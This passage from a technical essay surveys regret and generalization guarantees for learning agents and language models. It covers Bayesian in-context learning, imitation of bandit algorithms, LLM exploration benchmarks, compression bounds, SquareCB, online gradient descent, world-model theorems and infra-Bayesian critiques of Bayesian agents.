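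One possible explanation is that the network remembers the training tasks imprecisely. To test this, Raventós and colleagues changed the memorizing predictor's prior so that it spread slightly around each training task instead of covering only the exact tasks. The transformer still did better than this predictor, even when they chose the amount of spread that worked best on new tasks.

The threshold varied between networks. A smaller transformer crossed it between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, lowered the threshold but worsened performance. Each doubling of the number of dimensions, from 8 to 16 to 32, roughly doubled the threshold, which is slow growth given how quickly the space of possible tasks expands.

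This experiment shows how much a misspecified prior can hurt prediction. The memorizing predictor gives a new task zero prior weight, so the log(1/w) bound is infinite. After many examples, the predictor settles on the training task closest to the new one. By a rough calculation, even with 32,768 training tasks to choose from, this typically adds a squared error of about 0.9 to each prediction, on top of the unavoidable 0.25 from noise. More examples can't remove this added error. Ridge regression's error keeps shrinking, and its total excess log loss on any task of this kind grows only logarithmically with the number of examples.

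A proof that a network does exact Bayesian updating over its training tasks would therefore suggest that it will do poorly on other tasks. The network that departs from the prior over its training tasks has the better guarantee. It is still close to Bayesian, but its prior is the wider population of tasks, which suited the test because the new tasks came from the same Gaussian distribution. A task outside that distribution, such as one in which y depends on the square of x, would be outside both priors.

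### Which prior does training choose?

Why would training ever prefer the predictor with the higher loss? Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a tradeoff between loss and complexity. They treat training itself as a Bayesian choice between the two predictors. After N training steps, the log odds in favour of the memorizing predictor are

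γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK.

ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training tasks, and ΔK is how much more complex it is. To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed each predictor's code and data with ordinary compression software and raised the compressed size to a power β. The memorizing predictor has to store every task, so its complexity grows with M. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. As N grows, the loss term becomes large enough to offset the complexity term, and the network starts to memorize.

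They fitted α, β and γ to transformers' predictions for linear regression, a classification task and guessing the mixture of balls in an urn. They then checked the model on combinations of N and M left out of the fit. The model explained 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions for regression, and its predictions for the urns had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the transformers'.

The fit is impressive for so few numbers, but SGD still differs from an ordinary Bayesian learner, for which evidence grows in proportion to the amount of data. Here it grows like N^(1−α), so if α were 1/2, a hundred times as much training would provide only ten times as much evidence. Wurgaft and colleagues also chose settings where two predictors explain nearly everything, and they tested the formula on sequences from the training tasks, not on new tasks.

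In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) use singular learning theory to reach a similar explanation. They trained two-layer transformers on Raventós and colleagues' regression problem with slightly less noise. With up to 128 tasks, the fully trained networks approximated the memorizing predictor, and with 362 or more they approximated ridge regression. With 16 to 128 tasks, the networks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it.

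The free energy formula from the previous section predicts such a turn once n·ΔL exceeds Δλ·log n. For example, if memorizing lowers the average loss by 0.001 but raises λ by 10, the posterior switches at about 117,000 training sequences. Carroll and colleagues estimated λ for their trained networks and found that it rose with the number of memorized tasks, as the explanation requires, but stopped rising above 32 tasks.

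The formula also implies that every network should memorize if it trains for long enough, because n grows faster than log n. But Carroll and colleagues found that above the threshold, their networks never switched from ridge regression to memorizing. They suggest that the networks may have lacked capacity or training time, or that SGD may differ from Bayesian learning here, and they leave the question open. Raventós and colleagues had trained their smaller transformer four times as long, and the threshold did not move. Wurgaft and colleagues, however, found that even with many tasks their networks moved slowly towards memorizing, and that the time until the switch grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

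If Wurgaft and colleagues are right, a finished network's prior depends on when its developers stopped training. A network that adapts well to new tasks might adapt less well after further training on the same tasks. In their experiments, wider networks also memorized more readily. We can't tell from these experiments which side of the threshold a large language model is on, because its training text covers far more tasks and nobody has a good way to count them.

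Wurgaft and colleagues say that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. This seems right, but it means we can't infer much about a network's regret from the claim that it is Bayesian until we specify the prior.

### Do language models update like Bayesians?

Nobody can write down a language model's prior, but some tests don't require it. In the coin example, the forecast after 7 heads in 10 tosses was 2/3. Another head would raise it to 9/13, and a tail would lower it to 8/13. The expected forecast after the next toss is

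(2/3) · (9/13) + (1/3) · (8/13) = 2/3,

exactly what it was before. A Bayesian who treats the order of the tosses as irrelevant can't change the forecast, on average, by imagining more tosses. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested several older models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B, GPT-3 and GPT-4. It gave each model 50 simulated coin tosses, had the model continue the sequence many times, and checked whether its forecasts drifted more than a Bayesian's would. Most models passed when they continued for 25 tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but more of them failed when they continued for 100. Most models also failed with numbers drawn from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a test that described patients' symptoms in ordinary language.

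Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, but the tests rule out only Bayesian predictors that treat the order of the data as irrelevant. A language model's training text contains many lists with trends in them. An ideal Bayesian predictor of such text would give some weight to a trend, so it could fail the same tests.

Failing the tests also doesn't imply high regret. A model's forecasts might drift when it is fed its own output for 100 steps and still be accurate one step ahead on real data. Another of their results is more relevant to regret. The variance of a Bayesian's beliefs about a coin's bias shrinks roughly like 1/n after n tosses. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 it shrank more slowly, which suggests that they learned less from each toss. If a predictor's squared error falls like 1/n, its total excess loss grows like log n, but if the error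 falls like 1/√n, the total grows like √n. After 10,000 tosses, ignoring constants, those totals are about 9 and 100.

### Inheriting a regret bound by imitation

So far, the bounds for trained networks have relied on their resemblance to a Bayesian predictor. A more direct approach is to train a network to imitate an algorithm that already has a regret bound. One such algorithm for slot machines is UCB (upper confidence bound). It adds a bonus to each lever's average payoff so far, larger for levers it has tried less often, and pulls the lever with the highest total. LinUCB extends this idea to actions described by d features, where an action's average payoff is a weighted sum of its features.

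Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, prove that a transformer can inherit such a bound. The trainers record n runs of T steps each, in random environments from a fixed distribution. They label every step with the action that an expert algorithm recommends, and then train the transformer to predict the labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference between the transformer's expected total reward and the expert's is at most

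c · T² · √R · (√(log(𝒩T/δ)/n) + √ε),

where c is a constant. The number ε is the approximation error, which measures how closely the best setting of the weights can reproduce the expert. The term with n in it is the generalization error. It shrinks as the number of runs grows, but is larger for bigger networks, whose size enters through 𝒩. R measures how much the recorded runs differ from those the expert would produce. The factor of T² appears because errors compound. A wrong action early in a run can lead to situations that the training data rarely cover, and the transformer may then make further mistakes.

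The transformer's regret is at most the expert's regret plus this difference. If LinUCB both records the runs and labels them, R is 1, and the bound on the transformer's regret, up to constants, is

d√T · log T + T² · √(log(𝒩T/δ)/n).

The first term is LinUCB's own near-optimal regret. Lin and colleagues prove similar results for Thompson sampling and for an algorithm that handles small decision processes with several states.

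The theorem assumes that:

- The environments in use come from the same distribution as those in training, and the bound is an average over that distribution.
- Some setting of the weights comes close to reproducing the expert. Lin and colleagues prove this for their three algorithms, using a transformer with a slightly unusual attention mechanism.
- Training finds the weights that make the recorded labels most probable.
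- Rewards are bounded, and the recorded runs cover the situations that the expert would reach.

The third assumption raises the same problem as the first learner. Lin and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist and that the most probable weights imitate the expert well, but they don't prove that SGD finds such weights. In practice SGD may come close enough, and a developer can partly check this by measuring the loss.

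The fourth assumption can also be hard to meet. Suppose the expert always picks one particular action out of ten, while the actions in the recorded runs are chosen at random. R is then 10^T, so the bound is useless for all but the shortest runs. If recordings of the expert are added and make up half of the runs, R is at most 2.

Even with R equal to 1, the bound is far too weak for realistic amounts of data. In one of Lin and colleagues' experiments, runs lasted 200 steps and the agent chose among ten actions with five features each. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a transformer of the size in the theorem would need around 10¹⁸ recorded runs for the generalization term to be as small as LinUCB's own regret. The small transformer that Lin and colleagues trained on 100,000 runs had regret close to LinUCB's and lower than Thompson sampling's. So the theorem explains why imitation can work,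 but the bound doesn't explain how well it worked here.

Imitation can also produce an algorithm that nobody demonstrated. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer to predict the best action in an environment from earlier interactions with that environment. The trainers know the best action, which the transformer has to infer. The transformer's log loss is lowest when the probability it gives each action equals the posterior probability that this action is best. Choosing actions with those probabilities is Thompson sampling, so Thompson sampling's regret guarantees then apply. Lee and colleagues also prove that, even when a poor algorithm generated the interactions in the training data, the transformer can learn faster than that algorithm.

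All of these guarantees hold only within the training distribution. Lin and colleagues report that in early experiments, their transformers did not generalize well to shifted reward distributions or longer runs. Poor generalization to longer runs is a serious problem because sublinear regret matters most there.

### How well do language models explore?

No such theorem covers general-purpose language models. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) finds that few papers in this area offer strong regret guarantees. Researchers have therefore mostly measured regret directly.

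*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) mainly tested language models in settings where the agent sees the loss every action would have incurred, so it doesn't need to explore. The models of the time had sublinear regret on many of these problems, including some repeated games. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) tested whether language models explore without special training in the harder settings that require it. Earlier transformers had learned to explore when researchers trained them on examples of exploration.

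*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) identified three common failures in language models. The models chose greedily, taking whichever action had given the best rewards so far, favoured actions that appeared often in their input, and failed to act on knowledge they had, which the paper calls a "knowing-doing gap". Fine-tuning the models by reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning made them explore more and narrowed this gap.

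In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models trained on slot-machine problems, either by imitating UCB or by reinforcement learning, did about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, even in runs six times as long as those in training. But the paper also asks whether low average regret means that a model has learned a robust way to explore.

A short test can rank two agents' long-run regret in the wrong order. Suppose a greedy agent finds the better lever quickly in 95% of runs but gets stuck on the worse one in the other 5%, and that the worse lever gives 0.2 less reward per pull. The agent's average regret is 0.01 per step, or 10 after 1,000 steps. An algorithm whose regret after T steps is about √T would have a regret of about 32 by then, so the greedy agent looks better. After a million steps, the greedy agent's regret is 10,000 and the other algorithm's is 1,000.

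Counting the runs that get stuck is therefore useful. *DORA Explorer* (2026) reports the share of runs in which an agent never picks the best lever after the halfway point. If that share stays above zero as runs get longer, regret grows in proportion to T, so no sublinear bound can hold.

Several tests from 2026 found agents that got stuck. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had 50 rounds to learn which of two others did the work it delegated better. Over 30 runs, the UCB algorithm mostly chose the better one but occasionally tried the other. The language models usually settled on one within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one.

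The wording of the prompt also affects how models explore. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that explicit prompting made older models explore significantly more efficiently, and *Semantic Bandits* (2026) concludes that the meaning of the options' names biases exploration. A Bayesian would also use the names, since a button labelled "jackpot" might well pay more. But if the names are misleading, the agent starts with a bad prior and has to explore enough to correct it. A regret measurement therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, and might not hold if the wording changes.

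The most recent test, *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), gave models a limited number of noisy measurements and then had them pick an option. It includes GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September 2026. These are the results for three of its five models:

| Model | Value of final pick | Exploration loss | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.701 | 1.04 | 0.02 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7.672 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
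| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.688 | 0.70 | 0.38 |

The numbers in each row add up to about 8.76, which appears to be the value of the best available option. All three models fell short of it by nearly 1.1. Of the three, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the least through poor exploration and the most through poor selection among the options it had measured. Gemini 2.5 Flash did the reverse. When measurements are noisy, exploration and selection trade off, because a measurement of a new option can't also be used to confirm a promising one.

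The newer models' final picks were no better than those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came out in June 2025. The researchers turned the models' reasoning off or to its lowest setting, and the prompt didn't mention measurement error or that measurements could be repeated. The results therefore describe what these models do by default with little reasoning. They might do considerably better with more.

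More reasoning doesn't always help, though. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) had models choose successive batches of experiments. Reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces, but their intention to explore didn't correlate with how novel or rare their choices were, and correlated only weakly with how much new ground they covered. This resembles the knowing-doing gap that Schmied and colleagues found in earlier models.

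A language model that can use tools can also run UCB as a program and follow its recommendations. Its regret would then be the same as UCB's, regardless of how SGD had shaped its weights. In the biochemical experiments, giving the model a tool that estimated uncertainty made its stated intentions match its choices better on all three measures. But the agents still performed worse than the tools they were using, including UCB, and UCB's bound applies to an agent only while it follows UCB's recommendations.

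## Which guarantees hold however the network was trained?

UCB has a regret bound because the algorithm is simple enough to analyse. Nobody can analyse SGD on a large network in the same way, but some theorems don't require an analysis of the training process. They rely on something a developer can measure, such as the network's compressed size or its prediction errors, and they would hold even if someone had guessed the network's weights.

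### A bound from compression

Suppose someone chooses a network h before seeing any data. Let R̂(h) be its error rate on n independent examples and R(h) its error rate on the whole distribution they come from. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that R(h) exceeds R̂(h) by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). With 10,000 examples, the probability of a gap above two percentage points is at most about 1 in 3,000.

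This doesn't apply directly to a trained network, because training picks a network that does well on the examples, and it may do well partly by luck. The solution is to cover every possible network at once. Before seeing the data, give each network a prior weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then choose t separately for each network, so that its chance of exceeding the limit is δ · P(h):

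t = √((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ)) / 2n).

The chance that at least one network exceeds its limit is at most the sum of these chances, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every network stays within its limit, including whichever one training produces.

Compression supplies a convenient prior. Fix a file format in advance, in which no valid file is the beginning of another, and give a network that compresses to K(h) bits a weight of 2^(−K(h)). Such weights always add up to at most 1. The bound becomes

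R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((K(h) log 2 + log(1/δ)) / 2n).

The quantity log(1/P(h)) also limits a Bayesian mixture's regret, but here nobody updates the prior, and the network doesn't have to use it. A badly chosen prior only makes the bound looser. However, this bound requires the examples to be independent draws from the distribution the network will later be used on, whereas the Bayesian bound holds for every sequence of data.

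With 50,000 images, a network that compresses to 1,400 bits has a true error rate at most about ten percentage points above its training error, with 95% confidence. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels from ten classes almost certainly can't compress below about 166,000 bits, because anyone with the compressed network and the images could recover the labels. At that size, the bound adds more than 1 to the training error, so it is vacuous. Unlike the older guarantees, this one can distinguish real labels from random ones, because it depends on what the network learned.

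### Bounds for language models

Non-vacuous generalization bounds are harder to prove for language models because their files are enormous, the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text depend on each other, and log loss has no upper limit. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first such bounds. It treated whole documents as the independent examples and mixed a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions, which caps the loss on any token.

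A version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights has a proven loss of at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. The guarantee required a model that compresses into a small file, so the model was trained in a very restricted form, with far fewer numbers to adjust. Its measured loss was 10.53 bits, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. The ordinary GPT-2 model performed much better, with a measured loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound was 70.76, which is too high to be useful because uniform guessing has a lower loss. The same method gave a bound of 12.01 bits for a model with 849 million weights.

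Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead of documents. A dataset has far more tokens, so the bound can tolerate much larger files. They took Meta's LLaMA2 models, stored at about two bits per weight, and evaluated them on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens:

| Model | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Bound on error rate for the next token |
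|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 47.50% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion weights | 4.51 | 47.85% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | 6.39 | 58.26% |
| Uniform guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

These models write good text, but the largest has the weakest bound because of its file size. By the formula above, its 140 billion bits add about 20 percentage points to the bound on its error rate, while the smallest model's 14 billion bits add about 6.

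However, the token-level guarantee limits the average loss over new draws of each next token only when the preceding text comes from the dataset. It doesn't cover new preceding text.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. They used the Pythia models, which start at 70 million weights, but left out the largest (12 billion) because it failed to compress properly. Their bound accounts for how much the loss varies between tokens. When the loss varies little, the main part of the gap shrinks in proportion to the compressed size per training token, rather than to the square root of that ratio.

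For a typical model, they guarantee that the expected loss is at most about 1.8 nats per token above the training loss (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss is about 2 nats, so the bound on expected loss is about 3.8 nats. A bound of about 11 nats would be vacuous, because uniform guessing achieves that. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to giving the right token a probability of around 13.5%, and a loss of 3.8 nats to about 2.2%, which is still about a thousand times better than uniform guessing.

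*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest bounds, which come from compressing a network's training instead of its weights. A "student" network generates random batches of text, and a "teacher" network trained on real data picks the one the student trains on next. The compressed file records only these picks. Each pick takes about as many bits to record as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, which is small when the two nearly agree. Anyone with the file can rerun the student's training and get exactly the same network.

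This takes about one bit per weight for models trained at the compute-optimal ratio, and fewer for larger models. The resulting bounds are tighter than those from 4-bit compression, even assuming that 4-bit compression does no damage, and they get tighter with scale. But they apply to the student, so a developer who trained a model in the usual way would have a guarantee only for a copy of it.

### A bound for reinforcement learning

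All of these bounds concern predicting text. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended the method to language models trained on rewards that a program assigns by checking, for example, whether an answer is correct. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, which has four billion weights, and compressed only the changes that this training made to the weights.

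They first trained a teacher by ordinary reinforcement learning, without regard to file size. They then trained a student to imitate it by adjusting very few numbers, and rounded each to one of five levels. The theorem allows this because the penalty depends on the size of the final file, not on the computation used to find it. By their formula, a 5,000-bit file and 450,000 training problems give a penalty of about seven percentage points.

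The tests covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 6–11% below the student's measured accuracy in every domain, and 9–51% above the original model's accuracy. In the database task, the model could query the database for up to five turns before answering, so the result covers a simple kind of agent. The theorem still holds over many turns if the environment responds predictably, or if its randomness has a fixed distribution, but not if the environment changes between training and use.

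When only the changes are compressed, the proof assumes that the original model was fixed before anyone drew the training problems. Many of these problems came from public datasets, and if Qwen3.5-4B had already been trained on some of them, its training accuracy could be too high because of information that the 5,000 bits don't count.

Since the best possible accuracy is 100%, a guaranteed accuracy of 70% would also bound regret at 0.3 per problem, or 0.3T after T problems. A network with fixed weights that starts each problem afresh doesn't improve, so no bound of this kind can be sublinear.

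A developer who only wants to know a network's accuracy can more simply measure it on a test set. If the network is fixed before anyone looks at the test set, the bound needs no compression term. With 10,000 fresh problems, the true accuracy is at most about 1.2 percentage points below the measured accuracy, with 95% confidence. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this for labelled data from a new distribution. Compression bounds are therefore most useful for explaining why networks do well on data they haven't seen.

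### Do these bounds explain deep learning?

Andrew Gordon Wilson, who co-wrote all four papers above on language-model pretraining, thinks they do explain much of it. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that understanding deep learning never required new ideas about generalization. Theories that penalize the size of a hypothesis class can't explain why huge networks work, but decades-old bounds that use a prior can. A learner can generalize with an enormous hypothesis class as long as it prefers simple functions that fit the data, a preference he calls a soft inductive bias.

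His example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty that grows with each term's order. It fits simple data with a simple curve, but it can also fit pure noise. He argues that the random-label experiment therefore makes deep learning no more mysterious than this polynomial. He also reports that a Gaussian process can reproduce the experiment with partly random labels, and that earlier work bounded the error of a network with millions of weights at 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

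Wilson doesn't think SGD is necessary for generalization. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew random weights until a network fit the training data. Networks found this way could generalize about as well as trained ones. The method can work only on small problems, but the result supports Mingard and colleagues' explanation based on volumes in weight space.

An older blog post, *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?*, objects that a generalization bound is a mathematical truth and makes no predictions that an experiment could refute. The post was mainly about bounds that ignore which function the network learned. Its objection is weaker for compression bounds, because they explain generalization only if trained networks compress well, and researchers could have found that they don't. Qiu and colleagues also used their bound to predict that a model trained repeatedly on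 the same 100 million tokens would gradually overfit, with the best guarantee after about one pass.

The post's other complaint, that we still don't know why gradient descent finds networks that generalize, is harder to answer. A compression bound starts from the network that training produced, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't explain why that network's complexity is low. Training doesn't always find a simple solution when one exists. For example, a parity over 50 bits can be specified in 50 bits, so a network that computed it would have an excellent bound, yet SGD on ordinary networks doesn't find such a network. The network SGD does find has a training error near 50%, so its bound is true but useless.

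Wilson gives a good explanation of why a network that fits its data and compresses well should do well on similar data, but a developer can't use it to predict whether training will succeed on a new problem.

The bound also guarantees little on new distributions, which is a bigger problem for agents than for classifiers. An agent's input contains its own earlier outputs and the environment's responses to them, so a small change in behaviour can lead to inputs unlike any in the training data. A bound that only covers predictions made after text from the dataset doesn't apply to these inputs.

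### Turning predictions into actions

An agent that learns while it acts needs a different kind of guarantee. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, showed how to get one from any sufficiently good predictor. Their algorithm, SquareCB, is for contextual bandits, which are problems where the agent receives some information before each choice and then observes the outcome of only the option it chose. For example, a website uses a visitor's profile to recommend one of K articles, and gets feedback only on whether the visitor liked that article.

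Each round has four steps:

1. A network, or any other predictor, estimates the loss of every action in the current situation.
2. The algorithm finds the action b with the lowest estimate.
3. Every other action a gets the probability 1/(K + γ · (estimate for a − estimate for b)), and b gets the rest. The number γ controls how quickly the probability falls as an action looks worse.
4. The algorithm draws an action from these probabilities, observes its loss, and gives the result to the predictor as a new example.

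With ten actions and γ = 316, an action that looks as good as the best has a 10% chance of being chosen. One that looks worse by 0.1 has a 2.4% chance, and one that looks worse by 0.5 has a 0.6% chance.

This rule prevents a bad prediction from hiding forever. If the network wrongly believes that a good action is bad, the algorithm still tries it occasionally, and the mistake shows up as prediction error. Foster and Rakhlin prove that in every round

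expected regret ≤ 2K/γ + (γ/4) · (expected squared error of the prediction for the chosen action).

The first term is the price of exploring, and it falls as γ rises. The second limits what the agent loses by trusting its predictions, and it grows with γ. Let R be a limit on the predictor's total squared-error regret over T rounds, meaning how much more squared error it makes than the best function in its class. Adding up the rounds and choosing γ to balance the two terms gives a total regret of order

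√(K · T · R).

For K = 10, T = 1,000,000 and R = 100, this is about 31,600, or 0.03 per step. With the theorem's constants and 95% confidence, the bound is about 175,000, or 0.18 per step, on losses between 0 and 1.

Dividing the formula by T gives a regret per step of roughly √K times √(R/T), where √(R/T) is the predictor's typical error. Regret per step therefore goes to zero only if the typical error does. In the example, the network's estimates are off by about 0.01, and regret per step is about 0.03.

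The reduction doesn't depend on how the predictor works, so the predictor can be a gradient-trained network. But the theorem makes two assumptions about it. The first is realizability, which means that some function in the predictor's class gives the true expected loss of every action in every situation. The guarantee weakens gradually if this is only approximately true. The second is that R is small for every sequence of situations and actions, including those the algorithm's own choices produce. Nobody has proved this for deep networks trained by SGD.

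While the agent runs, a developer can use the network's total squared error so far as an upper bound on R. This bound is informative only if outcomes are nearly predictable, because when they are noisy, even a perfect predictor makes large squared errors.

Predictors with a provably small R exist for some classes of networks. Foster and Rakhlin show that for networks whose weights satisfy certain size limits, the best possible regret grows like T^¾ when situations are drawn independently. The algorithm that achieves this keeps a huge list of candidate functions and weights each by how well it has predicted so far, which makes it very close to the idealized Bayesian agent, with similar computational demands.

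SquareCB also avoids the problem of traps instead of solving it. Each new situation can depend on the agent's earlier actions, but the theorem compares the agent with the best policy only on the situations the agent met.

### The regret bound for online gradient descent

In 2003, Martin Zinkevich proved a regret bound for gradient descent on simpler predictors. Suppose in each round t the learner picks weights w_t, then sees a loss function f_t and takes a step of size η against its gradient g_t. If the step leaves the allowed set of weights, the learner moves to the nearest allowed point. The losses can come from any source, even an opponent, and no hypothesis has to be true. The losses only have to be convex, meaning the loss curve never dips below any of its tangent lines.

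The proof is short. Let u be the best fixed weights in hindsight. Convexity implies that the learner's excess loss in a round is at most

f_t(w_t) − f_t(u) ≤ g_t · (w_t − u).

The right side also measures how far a gradient step moves the weights towards u. By expanding the square of the distance,

‖w_{t+1} − u‖² ≤ ‖w_t − u‖² − 2η g_t · (w_t − u) + η²‖g_t‖².

So whenever the learner has a large excess loss, it also gets closer to u, apart from a small error of size η²‖g_t‖². It can't keep getting closer forever. If the starting distance is at most D and no gradient is longer than G, adding up all T rounds gives

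regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2,

which equals D · G · √T for the best choice of η. With D = 10 and G = 1, regret after a million rounds is at most 10,000, or 0.01 per round.

This is a true best-in-class guarantee for a gradient method. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, it also covers a learner that stops updating and uses the average of all its past weights, which has an expected loss at most DG/√T above the best. The guarantee also supplies the missing R for SquareCB when the predictor is linear. Foster and Rakhlin note that online gradient descent then has an R of order √T, however many features there are. In the earlier example, R would be about 1,000 instead of 100, and SquareCB's regret would be about 100,000 before constants, or 0.1 per step.

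A deep network's loss is not convex in its weights. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves the network's function unchanged, so both settings of the weights have the same loss. If the loss were convex, it would be no higher at the setting halfway between them. But the two units are identical at that halfway setting, so they act as a single unit, and the loss is usually higher.

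The proof then fails at its first inequality. At a flat spot the gradient is zero, so the right side of the inequality is zero even though other weights may have a much lower loss. The learner stays where it is, and the difference in loss is added to its regret in every round. The networks that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained on large parities stalled in a similar way, and during the stall their regret relative to the best weights grew in proportion to the number of examples.

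The one exception is the infinite-width limit in which a network's internal features stay fixed. The network is then linear in its weights and common losses are convex in them, so the bound applies. Theorists have no general replacement for the convexity argument when the features change.

### What low regret implies about an agent

The results so far are meant to show that an agent has low regret. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) start from low regret instead, and prove that any agent whose regret is low enough on a wide range of goals must have learned to predict its environment, whatever its architecture and training.

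Their agent receives a goal along with its observations. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal in the set, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem gives a procedure that estimates P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

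√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The procedure gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a lever opens a door with an unknown probability. Before pulling it 100 times, the agent must commit to one of two outcomes: the door opens more than k times, or it opens at most k times. The agent succeeds if the outcome it chose occurs. If the probability is 70%, a competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is well below 70 and "at most k" when k is well above 70. An observer can infer what the agent has learned about the door from the value of k at which it switches.

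With 101 sub-goals and a failure rate of 10%, the estimate of a 50% probability is off by at most about 0.075. For an event with a probability of 1%, the maximum error is about 0.015, larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet this standard without distinguishing a rare event from an impossible one. In experiments, the average error fell roughly as 1/√n as agents learned to achieve longer goals. Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models even from agents that strongly violated the assumption about failure rates.

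The theorem of Richens and colleagues depends on the agent having long goals. They prove that when an agent cares only about what happens immediately after its next action, even perfect choices reveal nothing useful about the probabilities, because the agent only needs to know which action is best, not how much better it is. The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that has learned to pursue a single fixed reward, as in ordinary deep Q-learning.

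Richens and colleagues assume that the environment is finite, fully visible to the agent and unchanging, and that the agent's policy is not random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) argues that the conclusion still holds with partial visibility and randomness. Richens and colleagues also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes traps. So their theorem doesn't imply that a capable agent knows which of its mistakes would be irreversible.

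The theorem shows that the agent "contains" a model of its environment only in the sense that someone who could pose enough goals could work out the environment's probabilities from the agent's actions. It doesn't show that the network uses a model when it acts, or that researchers could find one among its weights. The theorem would also apply to a giant table listing a good action for every goal and history.

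The result is still useful for testing claims about gradient-trained agents. If a developer claims that an agent has a low failure rate in a simulated environment whose probabilities are known, a tester can give the agent the either-or goals and compare its implied probabilities with the true ones. Errors above the theorem's limit would prove the claim false. The tester doesn't need to find the best policy or look inside the network.

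## How do Bayesian agents fail when the truth is outside their hypotheses, and what does infra-Bayesianism repair?

A tester can compare an agent's implied probabilities with the true ones only when someone knows the true ones, as in a simulation. Outside simulations, the agent's hypothesis class almost certainly doesn't include the true environment. One reason is the size of the world, but there is a more basic one.

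A Bayesian agent has to compute what each of its hypotheses predicts, so every hypothesis must take less computation than the agent itself. But the agent's hardware is part of the world, so an exact model of the world would include an exact model of the agent, and none of its hypotheses can be that model. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to infra-Bayesianism, calls this limit irreflexivity. On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy adds a paradox in which an agent looks up a prediction of its own next action and then does the opposite, making the prediction false.

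Agents that try to predict each other have the same problem. If Alice simulates Bob while Bob simulates Alice, neither simulation ever finishes. Even AIXI, whose hypotheses include every computable environment, has no hypothesis for a world that contains another AIXI, because AIXI is not computable. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions one solution, reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. But every agent must use the same oracle, so someone would have to coordinate the agents' designs.

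If a Bayesian agent's prior leaves out the true hypothesis, Bayes' rule can't correct the omission, because a weight of zero stays at zero. Kosoy told the AXRP podcast that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

A commenter on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* doubted that a learner needs to simulate its hypotheses. Suppose a learner faces an unknown function on graphs (sets of points with lines between some of them). The function gives either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, or the size of the largest group with no connections between them. No efficient algorithm computes either function in general unless P = NP. But the learner can find out which one it faces by asking for the function's value on a graph of ten points that are all connected to each other, since the first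 function gives 10 and the second gives 1.

The respondent, apparently Kosoy, accepts the example but calls such cases contrived. The respondent considers it extremely implausible that anyone could specify a hypothesis class that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe, but gives no proof. The example also has a weakness as a model of an agent, because a learner that has identified the right function still can't predict its value for a difficult graph. An agent has to act on what it learns, so it needs hypotheses whose consequences it can work out.

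### A forecast that never settles

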